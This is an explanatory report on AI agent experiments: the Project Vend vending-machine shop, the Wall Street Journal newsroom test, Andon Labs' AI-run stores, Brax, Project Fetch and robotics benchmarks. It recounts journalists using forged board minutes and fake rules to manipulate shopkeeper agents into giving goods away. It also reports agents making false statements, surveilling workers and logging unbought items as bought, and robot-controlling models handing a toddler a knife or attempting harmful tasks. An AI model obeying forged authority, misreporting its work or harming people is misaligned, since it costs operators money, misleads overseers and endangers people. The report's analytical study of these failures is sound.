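The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared on the same day as the video. Anthropic had still not trained a model specially for shopkeeping, but it had changed a great deal else:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
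| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a "CEO" and a merchandise maker |
| Customer records | Claudius's own notes | Customer-management software |
| Research | Web search | Web search and a full browser |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York, London |

Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering anything. A person still had to approve purchases, because Anthropic did not give Claudius access to a payment system.

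The CEO was another copy of Claude, named Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one memo it banned profit margins below 50% and ended with an order to "build the empire". The memo also miscalculated the gap between current revenue and the quarterly target by about $64.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and according to the video, the shop made a modest profit over the second part of the experiment. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half.

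Anthropic suggested that the shop may have made money in spite of its CEO, Seymour. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a 10% discount gives up only a tenth. Learning Library's summary of the video instead says the supervising agent helped turn a failing experiment into a modestly profitable one.

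Seymour and Claudius sometimes chatted all night, and their business talk drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually curbed the rambling with firmer prompts. Seymour also shared many of the blind spots it was meant to correct in Claudius, because both ran on the same model.

Anthropic gave more of the credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. It even made money on some tungsten cubes after Andon bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay others to engrave them.

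The agents were still easily led into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO's name, a staff member convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had backed one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the new CEO.

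### The newsroom test

By then Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so the company lent it to the Wall Street Journal. The columnist Joanna Stern hosted the machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025 and stocked it herself. Her article, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet with an attached fridge and no sensors or locks.

The newsroom began with the phase-one version. It was strict while only a few people were talking to it, but became easier to manipulate once nearly 70 journalists had access. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's data journalism director, then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave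 them away. Its losses passed $1,000.

After a week the phase-two version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document claiming that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to Journal staff, along with fake board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour discussed the documents with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

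Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Graham added that Claudius ran on a model with fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use. Both points may be true, but a shopkeeper has to cope with a long run of messages. The newsroom result also supports Anthropic's doubts about the CEO, since the forgery fooled it as well as Claudius.

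### How much can one shop prove?

Project Vend had no control group, such as the same shop run by a human manager. In phase two the models, tools, prompts and agents all changed, with no clean break between the phases, and the employees who shopped there had grown tired of haggling. The 80% fall in discounts therefore can't be attributed to any one cause. Anthropic's view that procedures helped more than the CEO agent is an informed but untested judgement. Running the old model with the new checklist for a few weeks would have been an easy way to test it.

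The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees know how language models fail and many of them were trying to make this one fail for fun. An ordinary office would have caused less trouble, and a professional fraudster would have had more to gain and no reason to stop. The Journal's reporters were at least outside Anthropic's control, but a collapse made a better story for them than a shop that ran smoothly for three weeks.

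The project also generated publicity. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumed that Anthropic knew how the newsroom test would end. The advertising magazine shots covered the project in *Anthropic builds itself a shopkeepAIr* and listed two directors and two composers in the production credits. Retellings also exaggerated events. Landymore wrote in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* that the newsroom agent ordered "loads of PlayStation 5s", but Stern reported only one.

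Anthropic defends the free-form test by arguing that simulations are limited and that a real shop exposed the agents to situations nobody had planned. This is partly convincing, since a benchmark designer would probably not have invented the onion contract or the election of Mihir. The failures were real despite the publicity, and most of them embarrassed the company. But while a test like this can reveal new kinds of failure, it is poor at measuring how common they are or which fix works.

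### From the fridge to the high street

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by that month. In Andon's view, the best models could run one at a profit by the end of that year. In June 2026 Petersson went further, saying of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Lichtenberg reported the remark in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) without any comparison with a human operator to support it, and Petersson's company clearly benefits if people believe it.

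Lichtenberg also described a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One forged a letter on hotel notepaper to get a request approved, much as Long had forged board minutes, but Vendo refused. It handled the volume of orders less well. It recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

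In April 2026 Andon moved on to a full-sized shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed the staff, whom Andon formally employs. An AI-written entry in an incident database, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), records that Luna made false statements about the store, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

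Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that people at Andon dismissed a worker after reviewing Luna's recommendation, though headlines in August said that Luna had fired the worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The agents in the office had had similar memory problems. Luna recommended dismissal after Andon told it to search its memory for the rules and reconsider.

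By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the rest would last until about the following spring, with two years left on the lease. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop while an AI held a checklist. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon.

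An agent called Mona manages Andon's café in Stockholm, which received favourable early coverage in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But Mona had also made poor purchases. Citing Andon's own account, Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) noted that it had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By September both the café and the San Francisco shop were losing money, which Andon attributed partly to rent and wages. Petersson had said in June that agents do best when the business is simple.

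In September Andon opened a waiting list for Pion, the system it uses to run these businesses, so that other people could have agents run their companies. It hopes to learn from far more experiments than it could run itself. Andon acknowledges that many unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

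## What did he build for robot simulation at Google, and what did he test with robots at Anthropic?

Before he joined Anthropic, Freeman worked on simulated robots. In 2021 he and five colleagues at Google released Brax, the free physics simulator that supplied the four-legged Ant for his work on exploding gradients. He is the first author of the paper, *Brax* (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, 2021), and he and Erik Frey also wrote Google's announcement.

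### Why does a simulated robot need so much practice?

A policy usually starts with random parameters, so at first the robot twitches and falls over. The reward measures how well the robot is doing but not which joint movements helped, and finding that out takes a great many attempts. Freeman and colleagues write that training usually takes millions to billions of simulation steps, even for robots simple enough to describe with a few hundred numbers. At a hundred steps a second, a real robot would need almost four months of non-stop practice to complete a billion.

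Simulators are much faster than that, but in 2021 most of them ran on an ordinary processor (a CPU) while the neural network learned on a graphics chip (a GPU) or a TPU. The computer had to package the simulation data, send it across and unpack it. Freeman and Frey (2021) report in *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine* that the wait is more than 10,000 nanoseconds when data crosses a data centre's network, and less than one when the data is already on the chip. Large laboratories got round the problem by running thousands of machines at once, which most researchers couldn't afford.

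Brax runs the physics and the learning on the same chip. This is difficult because GPUs and TPUs are fast when they do identical arithmetic on thousands of sets of numbers, but ordinary physics code is full of "if" statements. For example, a program might run the code for a bounce only if a ball touches a wall. If it simulates thousands of balls and only some are touching a wall, the calculations are no longer identical.

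The most efficient remedy in Brax is a single formula that covers both cases. Let d be the gap between the ball and the wall, negative if the ball has sunk into the wall, and let k be the wall's stiffness. A simple version is:

force = k × max(0, −d)

Every simulation can run the same formula for the contact force, which is zero while the ball is clear of the wall and grows as the ball presses in. Where no such formula works, Brax either selects the right case before the simulation starts (for example, it leaves out collision code for two parts that can never meet) or calculates both outcomes and discards one.

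### Ten seconds to learn to run

Brax simulated the Ant at millions of steps per second on one chip and hundreds of millions on 64 linked TPUs. A typical single-threaded set-up with MuJoCo, the simulator most researchers used, ran at thousands, though Freeman and colleagues said comparing this with a TPU cluster probably wasn't fair.

Training time is a better measure of the speed-up. Brax trained the Ant to run in about ten seconds. With an ordinary MuJoCo set-up, training took close to half an hour according to the paper, or about three hours according to the announcement a month later, so Brax was either about 180 times or more than 1,000 times faster. The advertised range of 100 to 1,000 times roughly covers both. Even on a CPU, without special chips, Brax was more than ten times faster, partly because the simulator and the learner no longer ran as separate programs.

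The simulated humanoid had not learned its task after 500 million steps of PPO, although a different algorithm solved it. Preparing the code for the chip could take minutes, sometimes longer than the training.

Brax is also differentiable, which means it can compute how a simulation's outcome changes with its inputs. In principle, researchers can use this to train the policy by gradient descent instead of trial and error, but the gradient-based method that came with Brax tended to get stuck in local minima and did not produce a policy that could walk. Freeman and colleagues left better methods to later work. The fast results came from running thousands of simulations at once with PPO, not from the simulator's gradients.

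### What did the speed cost, and who uses Brax now?

The first version of Brax connected a robot's parts with stiff springs instead of exact joints. This kept the code simple but made the parts jitter, and each new scene could need a lot of tuning to stay stable. The collision method was also not fully physical. Brax checked every pair of objects that might collide, so the number of checks rose from 45 for 10 objects to 4,950 for 100.

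In tests, Brax conserved momentum and energy about as well as rival simulators. But Freeman and Frey said they had not addressed the problem of matching the real world, so an Ant that runs in Brax is no evidence that a real robot would run with the same policy.

In a short passage on social impact in the paper, Freeman and his five co-authors described control over robots as an opportunity to transform society, and warned that whether a tool like Brax spreads power or serves as a weapon "depends entirely on who is wielding it". They also worried that faster simulation might increase the total computing power spent on reinforcement learning, much as a new motorway can increase traffic.

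*A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) praised the single-chip design for cutting delays but called Brax poorly documented. By late 2026, Brax's developers maintained only the training code. Brax's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, directs users to MJX or MuJoCo Warp for physics and to MuJoCo Playground for ready-made tasks. MJX is MuJoCo rewritten in JAX, the library Freeman and colleagues had used for Brax. MuJoCo, Brax's old rival, has thus taken over the physics, in a form that runs on the same chips as the learning. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a September survey, still lists Brax among the differentiable simulators.

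### Project Fetch: can Claude help beginners program a robot?

In the Project Vend shop, people had done the physical work for Claude. As a next step, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people get a robot to do something. Nothing Anthropic's researchers have published traces these robot experiments back to Brax.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. In August 2025 the company took eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, and split them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1. The other had only the internet and its own skills. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, fetch a beach ball in three ways:

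1. with the manufacturer's handheld controller, for practice;
2. with a program of their own, after connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances);
3. with no human steering at all.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The robot programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

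Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers gave them a hint. Without that hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been wider.

The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. The steering program from the team with Claude was easier to use, though, because it showed live video instead of occasional still images. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. When their plot of the robot's position came out with its coordinates flipped, they switched to a completely different method, and went back to fix the bug only after that method failed. They also told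 the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, but an organiser grabbed the robot in time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was small. The eight participants worked in two teams, so the study compares only one team with one other, and a single strong programmer could have made much of the difference. All eight also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less used to AI. The study is decent evidence that Claude helps beginners connect to unfamiliar hardware, since the observers could see why one team got stuck. The halved time is much less reliable, because another pair of teams might have given quite a different figure.

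### Phase two: Claude without the team

The clearest sign of Freeman's part in the project is its follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), which refers to the first phase as something "we" ran. They write that before that phase they checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it couldn't even connect to the robot. Less than a year later, they gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task.

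| | Time on the four tasks that both human teams completed | Lines of code written in total |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Including a fifth task that only the team with Claude had finished, that team took 264 minutes in total and Opus 4.7 took just over 12. The model made some poor choices, such as using an outdated program to recognise the ball, but found ways to make them work.

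The comparison is not quite even, because connecting to the robot was the hardest part for the human teams, and Ilie and colleagues don't say whether those teams also started with someone plugging in the right cable. This seems unlikely to explain a nineteenfold difference, and the model was at least ten times faster on every task that either team had finished.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. People using the handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift off course and adjusting the next push. One of Anthropic's researchers, who knew more about robots than the original volunteers, wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do the same with more time and a better scaffold,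 but they did not report testing this.

They also point out that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, and that none of the tasks involved controlling the robot's movements at a low level, which is harder.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Freeman's next study took on that harder problem. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, published in July with Freeman as the last of four authors, tested a dozen language models, mostly on robots simulated in MuJoCo. The models controlled the robots in four ways:

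- **Direct control.** The model chooses each motor force or hand movement, sees the result and chooses the next one.
- **Written controllers.** The model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into actions, and the program then runs without it.
- **Trained policies.** The model decides on the reward, the neural network and the training schedule, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning and puts it to use.
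- **Supervising a pretrained policy.** A network that someone else has trained handles the detailed movements. The model gives it instructions such as "walk forward", or checks the movements it proposes and changes the bad ones.

The overall scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each score averages rescaled results across different robots and tasks, so 0.389 is not a 38.9% success rate.

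The models did badly at direct control, even though Berman and colleagues paused the simulated legged robots while the models generated each command. Balancing such a robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but a model needs 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one, so it is 200 to 400 times too slow. The hardest robot was the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced if it started upright.

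Several models did much better with the Go2 when they could write a program. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote controllers that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller, because training involves many more decisions that can go wrong. The exception was a pinball game that the researchers invented so that no model could have been exposed to it before. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good policy for it.

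For the robot arm, the researchers used 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, the best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and many models completed none. The researchers then gave the models a cursor, a small red cross they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

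Most other visual aids, including depth maps and labelled outlines of objects, made little difference, but a compass reading improved navigation for every model tested with it. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models mainly needed help with orientation, and the failures of a real Go2 in Anthropic's office were consistent with this. Opus 4.6 treated a small bin on its left as out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a glass door because its target was reflected in it. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors.

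### Does testing a model alone understate what it can do?

Berman and colleagues conclude from these differences that a safety test of the language model alone will underestimate what the whole system can do. A company that puts a model in charge of a robot will also give it a competent controller, and the same model can do far more with one than without.

The cursor result supports this well, because success rose fivefold when only the tool changed. But a simulator can supply an object's name and distance without error, while a real robot would have to work them out from its sensors, so the gain might be smaller outside the laboratory.

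Some tests paired the language models with MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. Every language model completed far more kitchen tasks with MolmoAct than without it, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often overrode movements that would have worked. MolmoAct supplied most of the skill on these tasks, so crediting the language model with the combined score would overstate its ability.

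A fairer test compares a model and controller working together with each working alone. The researchers came close to this with three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Several models did better than MolmoAct on these, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of them. This is the best evidence that a model and a controller together can do things that neither can do reliably alone, though it comes from only 36 trials per model. The argument holds up, although most of the visual aids added little or nothing. Evaluators would need to test a model with the tools its robot will have.

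The strongest models may no longer trail MolmoAct. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) cites two studies from that year in which OpenAI's Astra beat leading VLAs at handling objects.

Anthropic has also moved on to drones, in work that doesn't name Freeman. For Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Andon split the job of finding and following a person through an office into five parts and set a standard for each with programs its staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 met the standard on four parts in its best runs but on only three on average. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and it flew a real drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Testing the parts separately showed how close the model was to doing the whole job, which a single pass-or-fail test would not have shown.

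Tests without a robot can also make a model look safer than it is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested Claude models in everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Models in these tests often failed because they misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't represent everyday use. Another danger is that models will attempt harmful tasks without being tricked into them. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reported on tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, controlling real robot arms, tried to stab a baby doll and to mix bleach with other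 chemicals.
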